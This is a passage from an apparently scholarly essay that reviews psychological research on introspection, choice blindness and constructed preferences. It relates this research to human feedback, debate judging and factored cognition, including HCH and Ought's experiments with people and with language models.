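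However, the studies asked people to identify influences that are very difficult to detect in themselves. Of every 100 students who learned a word cue, about 20 gave the expected answer, and about ten of those would have given it anyway. For these ten, "my mother uses it" may have been the true reason. No student could tell whether they were one of the ten, because that depends on what they would have said without the cue. Experimenters can detect the cue's influence by comparing students who learned it with students who didn't, but an individual student can't make that comparison.

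*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) takes a related view of the stockings, arguing that the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding, and that sceptics have confused this process with its causes. On this view, a shopper could truthfully report that she compared the fabrics and the last pair seemed smoothest, without knowing why it seemed so. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with oversight. Even if a judge accurately reports that the last argument seemed strongest, developers still need to know whether it seemed so because it came last.

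Other critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of a related study found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their participants' reports. Their studies show that people can miss large influences on their choices, but are poor evidence of how often this happens.

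### Thinking aloud

From 1980 onwards, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they are attending to at the time, such as the running total in a mental sum, and saying it aloud adds little to what they are already doing. Reports are less accurate if the researcher waits until the task is over, because people forget, and less accurate still if the researcher asks why, because people then have to construct an explanation. Well-practised skills are hard to report because they no longer need attention.

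In later tests, delayed reports contained a good deal of forgetting and fabrication, which supported the doubts about them. For debate, this suggests asking judges after each round which objection they find most serious, instead of asking them to justify their verdict at the end. Amplification already works this way to some extent, because the person writes each sub-question before knowing the answer and so has no conclusion to defend.

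### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but had not led to a continuing programme of experiments. They had started one the year before. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give back the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

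Because people may not care much about photographs of strangers, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions instead. In the study, 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. One was that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come away and reversed two of the statements, for example by changing "forbidden" to "permitted". Their ratings had not changed, so on those two statements they now expressed the opposite opinion.

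Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of those reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

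These people may still have had opinions. Someone who understands the issue can argue for surveillance as well as against it, and on seeing a reversed answer may assume they misread the question the first time. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may partly reflect flexibility and openness to change. But the experiment shows that a good explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. Independent raters read the transcripts and guessed how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. Their guesses matched the ratings at least as well when the researchers had reversed the opinion (a correlation of 0.71) as when they hadn't (0.59).

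Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. Fifty people read pairs of AI replies, picked the better one and explained their choice on the next page. On four of each person's trials, that page showed the reply they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its accuracy.

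Wu argues that the preferences used for training are themselves unreliable. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the swap came after the participant had chosen. A reward model would learn from the original choice, which may have been sound. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs were probably close calls that were easy to mix up. The result is more worrying for anyone who treats annotators' written reasons as evidence of their values.

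Asking for reasons can also change the preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in choice blindness experiments come to like the swapped option more. A judge who explains a wrongly recorded verdict might come to believe it.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The strongest recent evidence for introspection comes from choices between options with several features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that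 best explained the choices.

In the simplest model, a home's value is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by that attribute's weight. Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.2, has a value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715. A small home with an excellent kitchen, scoring 0.3 and 0.9, has a value of 0.405, so this person should take the large one. A single choice is consistent with many sets of weights, and a hundred choices between different homes rule out most of them. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Only 40% of these participants added up all the attributes with graded weights, as earlier studies had assumed everyone does.

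The reported and calculated weights matched well. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of real films. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 excluding those participants. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. People were worse at describing their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

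Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to other people and paid them for working out the weights. These observers were reasonably accurate, but less so than the choosers. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that correct reports come from theories any stranger could apply. It doesn't quite prove that the choosers were introspecting, because people may know things about their own tastes that observers don't. However, observers of a similar age and background to the chooser were no more accurate than others.

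Both sets of findings can be true. The people choosing homes had instructions to pay attention to how they chose, and they rated influences that the researchers had listed in a table. The shoppers missed an influence that nobody had mentioned. Morris and colleagues didn't test whether people know about influences outside the table, such as which home appeared on the left.

If the form lists both accuracy and brevity, an evaluator could probably say how much one matters to them compared with the other, but still not know that they favour whichever answer comes first. Developers can test for this order effect without asking evaluators about it, by showing the answers in random order and checking whether the verdicts change.

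### Explanations that run out

People also overestimate how much they could explain. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how each device works, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because writing had exposed gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

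In experiments, the illusion of understanding was much weaker for facts, stories and procedures. This is encouraging for amplification, in which people have to supply a procedure. But the people in those experiments were thinking of familiar procedures. Someone who has to invent one for a new question may need to understand the subject first, and may wrongly feel that they do. A simple precaution is to have people write out their steps before they say how sure they are that the steps will work.

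Researchers disagree about whether people have reasons for their moral judgements at all. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Most said this was wrong. They gave reasons such as the danger of having a child, which the story had ruled out, and many kept their verdict after running out of reasons. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He argued that moral judgements come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly reason afterwards to justify them.

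Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many of these people did have reasons. Some didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong in itself. When the researchers set aside everyone who accepted either reason, almost nobody was left dumbfounded. In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected that accepting a reason when a researcher offers it doesn't show that the judgement was based on it. They set aside only those who had also stated the reason themselves or applied it consistently to other cases, and found dumbfounding again.

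McHugh and colleagues have the better test, because choice blindness shows how readily people adopt reasons after the fact. But choice blindness is also a problem for Haidt's view. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had a dependable gut feeling about each issue, a reversed opinion should have felt wrong to them.

### Preferences made while answering

People often seem to form a preference while answering a question, from whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences, and they depend on how the question is asked. They may therefore not be dependable enough for reward modelling to do without people's reasons.

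Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that which of two bets people prefer can depend on how they are asked. For example, one bet might offer a 90% chance of winning £10 and the other a 10% chance of winning £90, so that both pay £9 on average. People tend to choose the safer bet, but when they have to name a selling price for each, they often ask more for the riskier one. This is called a preference reversal. An annotator might likewise prefer the first of two AI answers when comparing them directly, but give the second a higher mark when scoring each separately.

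A third option can also change a choice between two others. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked one group to choose between two microwave ovens, and another group to choose between the same two and a more expensive one:

| Microwave oven | Share choosing it out of two | Share choosing it out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson, $110 after 35% off | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic, $180 after 35% off | 43% | 60% |
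| Larger Panasonic, $200 after 10% off | not offered | 13% |

Adding the $200 Panasonic raised the $180 model's share by 17 percentage points, probably because the $180 one looked like a bargain next to it. If people had settled preferences, the new oven could only have taken buyers away from the other two. The gain implies that at least 17 people in every 100 would have switched from the Emerson to the cheaper Panasonic just because the third oven was there.

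This matters for reward models because most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one option over the other. Relative to the Emerson, the cheaper Panasonic scores ln(43/57) = −0.28 in the first group and ln(60/27) = +0.80 in the second, so the two groups' choices imply opposite rankings of the same two ovens.

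*Cognitive and Neural Bases of Multi-Attribute, Multi-Alternative, Value-based Decisions* (Busemeyer et al., 2019) describes how a third option can change people's preference between two others when the options have several attributes. But Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that a closely related effect often disappears when people look at pictures or real products instead of numbers. Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied this literature to open-ended text, so nobody knows how much a third answer would distort the comparison of two others.

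Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about unfamiliar questions and questions of value. An annotator may have no view and answer only because the form requires it. Another may choose answer A in 75% of contexts, which is a weak but real preference. Two annotators may disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other comforting.

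Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these cases apart by asking the same question again later, or in different words. They removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, which changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100.

Inconsistency is clearly common enough to affect the results, but it is harder to say whether the verdicts are better with or without the inconsistent annotators. Those annotators may also have held different opinions from the others, in which case removing them excluded a group's views as well as reducing noise. Repeating the question also wouldn't catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, because that person would consistently answer a question the developers didn't mean to ask.

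### Knowing when one is right

A confidence rating is another report about oneself. Psychologists call a person calibrated if, of the answers they are 90% sure of, they get 90% right, and likewise at every other level. It is possible to be calibrated without knowing which answers are right. Suppose three judges each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 75 right:

| | Confidence on 50 easier questions (45 right) | Confidence on 50 harder questions (30 right) |
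|---|---|---|
| Dana | 75% | 75% |
| Eli | 90% | 60% |
| Fay | 99% | 80% |

Dana is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't show which answers to check. Eli is also calibrated, and gives higher ratings to the answers that are more likely to be right. Fay is overconfident, but she separates the easier questions from the harder ones as well as Eli does. Developers could test her on questions with known answers, find that she is right 90% of the time when she says 99%, and correct for it. They can't correct Dana's ratings in this way, because she rates every answer the same. UK AISI asks whether weighting judgements by confidence would improve training, and with judges like Dana it would make no difference.

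Real judges seem to be somewhere between Eli and Fay. Morris and colleagues cite several studies in which people's confidence in a choice tracked its quality. But the most confident judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were overconfident, like Fay.

We have much less reason to trust people's confidence in their own explanations. In an earlier experiment, Hall and colleagues found that people who didn't notice that their chosen jam or tea had been swapped were just as confident in their choice as usual. Morris and colleagues found that some people described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance, but questionnaires about how introspective people are did not predict who would be accurate. Developers can check a judge's verdicts against known answers, but checking the judge's reasons would require experiments that vary the supposed cause.

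### Whether decomposition needs a true account

Amplification may not need people to know how they think. A person who splits a question into smaller ones is proposing a method for answering it, and that method can work even if nobody thinks that way.

People can sometimes break a problem into parts without knowing how they solve it themselves, and arithmetic is the clearest case. Someone good at mental arithmetic may work out 47 × 36 by subtracting 3 × 36 from 50 × 36, or may not know how she does it. She can still ask one assistant for 47 × 30 and another for 47 × 6, then add 1,410 and 282 to get 1,692. The rules of arithmetic guarantee that this answer is correct, whatever method she uses in her head.

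Searching documents is similar. To find out whether a 300-page lease lets the tenant leave early, she can give each of 30 assistants ten pages and ask for any clause about ending the lease. She doesn't have to know how she recognises such a clause. The method can fail because a definition on page 3 may change the meaning of a clause on page 250. But she can discover this by trying the method on leases she has already read, and then add a step that sends the definitions to every assistant. As long as she can test the method by its results, she can get ideas for it from introspection or from anywhere else.

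Expert intuition is harder to explain. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had an important idea as he stepped onto a bus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead to it. Such an expert can pass on the conclusion but has no steps to give to assistants. Ericsson and Simon's account suggests that this gets worse with practice, since skills that no longer need attention leave little to report. OpenAI's physics debates had the same problem.

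A method can sometimes replace an expert without copying the expert's thinking. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgements. On the whole, these formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. A formula applies the same weights every time, so it removes the psychologist's random error but keeps the systematic error.

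Goldberg's formulas worked because somebody had already turned each patient into a list of scores. For a radiologist, the hard part may be noticing a faint shadow on the scan. A sub-question such as "Does this area look abnormal?" passes that whole intuitive judgement to an assistant without breaking it into smaller parts. The assistant could learn to answer it from thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but this method depends on those diagnoses and will not extend to questions without known answers. Experiments in which each person sees only one part of a problem can show how often people get stuck in this way.

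Moral judgement adds a further difficulty, because there may be no known answers to test a method against. Suppose a person divides Haidt's story into questions about harm, consent and deception, and the assistants find nothing wrong on any of them. Together, their answers imply that the siblings did nothing wrong. If the person still thinks they did, the division may have left out something that the person cares about and can't put into words, or the feeling may be a prejudice that careful thought ought to remove. Researchers can at least use the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, and see whether the person gives the same verdict a month later or when the story is worded differently. If the verdict changes, the person's view wasn't settled, so there was little for the division to miss. If it doesn't, the person has a settled view that the division fails to capture, but that view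 could still be a prejudice.

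## Dividing a question among people who each see a part

A well-divided question can still get a bad answer, because the people who answer the parts don't know what the parts are for. Amplification assumes that they don't need to know, and that many short, narrow pieces of work can add up to an answer none of the workers could have reached alone. Unlike workers in a car factory, who all know they are making cars, someone doing factored cognition may solve part of a physics problem without knowing that it has anything to do with physics.

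In amplification, the pieces are short because developers need many examples of people's work to train a model to imitate it. They can collect thousands of examples of ten minutes' work, but not of ten years' work.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano (2018) describes an ideal version of the process in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. The name HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH", is recursive like the process.

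Christiano first published the idea in 2016 as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems. It serves a similar purpose to reflective equilibrium in Irving and Askell's article. But in the versions people usually discuss for amplification, each copy of the person has only perhaps fifteen minutes to think, while the number of copies is unlimited.

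That number grows quickly. If every copy asks two questions, a tree with 20 rounds of questions has over a million copies at the bottom. Developers would never run the whole tree. Instead, each round of amplification training would add roughly one level to the tree the model imitates.

A reader who commented on Christiano's post pointed out that many different machines might satisfy the definition. If Hugh trusts the machine so much that he repeats whatever it tells him, a machine that always answers "yes" gives the same answers as Hugh, and so does one that always answers "no". A tree of limited depth avoids this problem, because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help.

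### Restricting what each person sees

In 2018, William Saunders pointed out that discussions of amplification had mixed up two kinds of worker. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read anything that fits into that time. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a fixed, limited set, and has to pass everything else along unread. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> possible messages would probably be safe and one of 10<sup>30</sup> probably would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>8</sup> possible two-word phrases, while 10<sup>30</sup> falls between the number of possible seven-word and eight-word phrases.

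The restriction is meant to stop harmful messages from spreading through the tree. A clever but misleading argument or a threat, for example, might turn a well-meaning person against the task, and that person could then send the same text to others. A larger tree has more places where this can start. If the set of allowed messages is small enough, developers can try to make sure in advance that none has this effect.

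Critics of HCH add that nobody has to attack the tree for this to happen. Suppose someone far down ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. People who find such a message hard to ignore will pass it on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree produces many of these messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people found hardest to ignore.

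But a low-bandwidth overseer loses most of what makes human judgement useful. Someone who translates two words at a time can't use their sense of the whole sentence. Saunders concluded that people would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, and that the AI would learn those methods instead of human reasoning. People in all the experiments below had far more than two words to read. If people can't divide a problem into ten-minute pieces, they probably can't divide it into tiny ones either, but success with ten-minute pieces would not show that tiny ones work.

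### How much a person can take in

The psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded in a 2001 review that people can hold about four chunks in working memory when they can't rehearse or regroup them. A chunk is anything a person remembers as a unit, so the letters F, B and I are one chunk for someone who knows the agency and three for someone who doesn't. Other researchers doubt that working memory has a fixed number of slots. They think people spread a limited resource over everything they are trying to remember, so each additional item makes their memory of the others less precise.

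Practice can enlarge the chunks. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who went from repeating seven digits to 79 after about 230 hours of practice, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times. When they tested him on consonants, he could repeat only about six. For factored cognition, this effect of practice matters more than the exact limit on memory. Someone who has read a whole case may group its facts into two or three chunks, while a newcomer sees ten separate facts. Written notes spare the newcomer from remembering all ten but don't show how they are connected.

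Other researchers have measured how many bits of information people exchange per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages. Speakers of some languages produce more syllables per second, but those syllables tend to carry less information. The average rate was about 39 bits per second.

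Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister later estimated that human behaviour in general conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. A good typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. At one bit per character, someone speaking at 160 words per minute produces about 13 bits per second, a third of the figure for speech above. Coupé and colleagues' figure is higher because they predicted each syllable only from the one before it. A listener who uses the whole conversation can predict the next syllable better, so it carries less new information.

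Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second, since the estimate leaves out the constant adjustments people make to keep their balance or control a hand. This is a good objection to a claim about the whole brain, but it makes little difference to factored cognition, where workers exchange only words. A more basic weakness for oversight is that the measurements are in bits, which measure how surprising a text is, not how well the reader understands it. A person can read a page of mathematics at normal speed and understand none of it, so reading time is only the minimum time that understanding takes.

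### A book in 27 parts

Suppose a team has to answer a question about a book of 100,000 words, and each person has fifteen minutes. At 250 words per minute, one person can read 3,750 words, so the team needs at least 27 readers. If each of them sends 100 words to the person at the top, that person has 2,700 words to read, which takes about 11 minutes and leaves four for thinking.

If the final answer requires all 27 reports to be right, and each reader is right 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95<sup>27</sup>, or 25%. To get a 90% chance, each reader would have to be right 99.6% of the time. The team can also employ more people:

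| Arrangement for each part | People needed below the top | Chance that all 27 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 27 | 25% |
| One reader, and a checker who corrects 80% of mistakes | 54 | 76% |
| Three readers and a majority vote | 81 | 82% |
| Five readers and a majority vote | 135 | 97% |

Voting works so well here because the example assumes that all errors are random. If 2% of the parts misled every reader, the chance of a perfect result could not exceed 0.98<sup>27</sup>, or 58%, however many readers voted. Voting also requires answers that people can count, such as yes or no, so the team can't take a majority of five different summaries. The table also assumes that the checker never introduces a new mistake, which is optimistic.

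How many of the 27 reports must be correct depends on the question. If the team wants to know whether most chapters mention money, a few mistakes will rarely change the answer. If it is looking for one sentence, the reader who has that sentence must notice it, and somebody can quickly check any false alarms from the others. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest when the answer depends on every part, as it does when the team is checking a proof.

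The summaries cause a separate problem, because each reader has to leave out 97% of the text without knowing what the others have found. If the book is a detective story, a reader may sensibly omit an unlocked window in chapter 3, and only the reader of chapter 22 learns that the thief never had a key. The person at the top could ask about windows in a second round, but only if the reports gave them a reason to.

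### A relay of programmers

Ought was the first organisation to study factored cognition extensively with people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell cited its project as an existing example of the kind of collaboration they wanted. In late 2018 Ought had two web apps, Mosaic and Relay. Mosaic required participants to work through a tree of questions and answers. Ought (2018) described Relay as a short exploratory project to see how people would divide up a problem without that structure.

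The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. In the relay, a player had ten minutes to work on the shared notes and code, then handed them to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Over three months, 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

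A ten-minute turn leaves little time to explain a problem. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task that needed no other knowledge, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The longest chain, with 41 players, made a lot of progress, but one line of their program was wrong and nobody found it, perhaps because finding a mistake requires understanding both the problem and the code.

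Before the experiment, one researcher predicted that solving a harder problem this way would take more than fifty times as long. The results do not show how much slower it is. The 48 hours in total averaged 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got no more time than a single programmer might have needed, even before counting the handovers. Ought did not run a careful comparison with people working alone, and the players had little chance to improve through practice. The organisers stopped without being able to tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the difficulty.

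### Dividing up the checking

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing up the work of finding an answer, as people did in Relay, to dividing up the work of evaluating one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Finding an answer to any interesting question had required enormous trees. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability from small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. And when a model can't imitate people perfectly, training it requires a way to judge which of its attempts are better, which evaluation provides.

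The new experiments were a kind of branching debate about music reviews:

1. Two experts read a review and gave different answers to a question about it. One was honest and the other was trying to mislead.
2. A judge, who could read at most 650 characters, had to pick the honest answer.
3. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, again one honestly and one not.
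4. A different judge decided which of these answers was honest, and could ask further questions in turn.
5. The experts could lie about anything except quotations and where they appeared in the review.

The trees became huge again. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months and never reached a verdict. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as an ordinary debate follows one line of argument. Ought had also expected participants to discover good strategies through play, but the strategies they found mostly suited the particular rules and the music reviews. It decided to have a few of its own people work on strategies full time. At that point Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

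### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) next tried something simpler. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim from a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

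Each judge saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and said how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and had to assume the subclaims were true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Without any argument, judges did no better than chance. When the arguments were divided into steps, 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones were accepted under the best settings. This is encouraging because most false arguments contained a step that people could recognise as weak without seeing the rest.

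But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to decide whose rating to use and how high it had to be. The best settings used almost the lowest rating that anyone gave a step and required it to be above 23%. When Ought instead took a rating a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required 50%, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so only 28 of the 49 verdicts were right. The experiment also didn't show whether dividing an argument into subclaims gave better results than supporting the main claim directly with quotations.

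In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under the second settings, they had failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Nothing showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer was in fact praising the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation makes that point.

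Another claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sound like descriptions of teenagers. Other details in the review showed that the activists were older, but these were spread over thousands of characters. True claims failed for a similar reason when the evidence was indirect. In one review, a whole paragraph of description gave a good impression of the film, but no single sentence said much about its quality.

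Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in words, simplifying each step and building larger trees. It hoped to show that accuracy increases with tree depth. According to a list of its posts, it then moved on to forecasting and later to Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. In a 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had felt about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or the task was too complicated. Building a product gave the team a clearer idea of which tasks mattered. The experiments with people ended before they had shown that factored cognition works, but Ought's change of direction is not evidence that it fails.

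### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists have much more evidence on a related problem, which they call a hidden profile. Suppose three people are choosing between two flats. Flat A has six advantages and flat B has three, all equally important. Everyone knows all three advantages of B, but each person knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees three points for B and two for A, and prefers B. If they pooled what they know, they would see six points for A and three for B, and prefer A.

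In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how groups decide when each member has only part of the information. Groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on all the information. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the experimenters divided the information in a way that hid the candidate's strengths, an arrangement called a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did, although the members still had all the information between them. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which every member had all the information.

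Part of the explanation is probability. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>), compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. People also tend to keep their initial preference even after the missing facts come out.

A tree of consultations would not have all of these problems, because its workers don't discuss anything as a group and may not know enough about the main question to have a preference. But the person at the top still needs facts that only one worker has, and whether they get them depends on what the workers report. If the three people in the example report only which flat they prefer, the top person sees three votes for B, but if they report the advantages they know of, the top person can count six for A. Workers should therefore pass up evidence as well as verdicts,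 though evidence takes more words and space is limited.

Each additional level also requires someone to retell what the level below reported. In 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass information along a chain of ten, starting with someone who had read articles about the disputed risks of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter and less accurate. People's level of concern survived better than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already thought. In a deep tree, the person at the top might reliably learn that someone below was worried, but be much less likely to learn the actual reason.

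Chains can also make progress that nobody in them understands. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people took turns moving weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Over chains of five people, the wheels got faster, but people's understanding of why did not improve. When participants could also pass on their theories, these were often incomplete and discouraged the next person from trying anything else. A worker in a tree whose instructions include a confident but incomplete explanation may likewise consider only what that explanation covers.

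### Division by language models

Language models can now do the workers' part, which allows far larger trees than any group of volunteers could run. In early attempts, errors accumulated. EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. Working step by step, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2%, so dividing the problems helped even though errors increased with each level.

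In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to whole books. A model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. Human evaluators could judge each summary against the short text it came from, without reading the book. A few of the final summaries were as good as ones written by people, but many read like a list of events instead of a coherent story, perhaps because each step kept the events in its own section and nobody saw how they were connected.

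Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in 2025 that a tree or chain can be almost arbitrarily long if the steps are simple enough. They tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model asked for each move only once would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. They instead asked a small model for each move several times, in separate conversations, until one answer was three votes ahead. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these tended to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

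This largely resolves the worry that errors compound across steps, as in 0.95<sup>27</sup>, provided that errors are mostly random. It is little evidence about how to divide a question, because the researchers supplied the method for solving the puzzle and each step contained everything needed for the next move. Elicit works on somewhat less tidy questions. In an example from Ought, "Was this a double-blind study?" leads to whether there was a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. People designed this division, and they can easily check the last answer.

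More recent systems choose how to divide the task themselves. In the recursive language models that Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab described in 2025, a model writes short programs to search a long text and sends selected passages to copies of itself. It can change its plan after seeing the results, which the readers of the book in 27 parts could not do. These systems handle texts much longer than the model can read at once. However, a person overseeing one would have to judge whether the model divided the task sensibly, and the answers to the parts may not reveal a bad division.

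### Understanding that needs one mind

Many engineers and researchers object that most hard problems can't be divided among people, because solving them depends on knowing several parts at once. For example, the best way to fix a problem with an instrument's laser may be to change the software, but a laser specialist who knows nothing about the software will never suggest that. Teams deal with this by constantly explaining things to each other so that their knowledge overlaps. Ten people can do that, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would spend all of it on explanations.

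In the book example, many more readers are needed if the answer depends on connecting two passages, neither of which seems important without the other. The simplest way to make sure someone reads both is to cut the book into 54 pieces, each half as long as before, and give every possible pair to a different reader. That takes 1,431 people and about 358 hours of reading, while one person could read the whole book in under seven. If the answer depends on three passages, giving every possible group of three from 80 shorter pieces to a different reader takes 82,160 people.

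One better method is to have readers list every person and object in their part, then compare the lists. This works for a clue such as an unlocked window, but not for a connection that nobody thought to list, such as a change in how the narrator describes her brother. Expert intuitions that people can't put into words are even harder to handle this way, because they can't be listed at all.

Defenders of factored cognition reply that a tree of AI systems has advantages over a company. The copies don't compete for promotion, and developers can write one elaborate set of rules for cooperation and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. These are real advantages, but critics point out that many organisations full of honest, helpful people still coordinate badly. The Relay players had no reason to compete either. Good rules might have helped them, and experiments with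 people could still test whether such rules would help enough.

Another reply is that only the person's contribution has to be short. A trained assistant may have learned a whole field, so it could connect the laser and the software in a single step. This is probably right about finding answers, and it is one reason Ought stopped trying to build them from small pieces. The difficulty then lies in checking the answers. If the assistant's idea depends on understanding that no person has, the person has to trust it or ask for an argument in small steps, and an honest argument may be too long or have flaws that nobody can locate, as in OpenAI's physics debates.

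Ought's experiments with film reviews suggest that checking one step at a time is better at catching a bad step than at noticing a missing one. A judge can reject a claim if the quotation given for it doesn't support it, but a judge who sees only part of the argument is unlikely to know what the rest of the text would have added. A tree of sub-questions therefore needs someone like the opponent in a debate, who has seen the whole text and is free to point out omissions in their own words.

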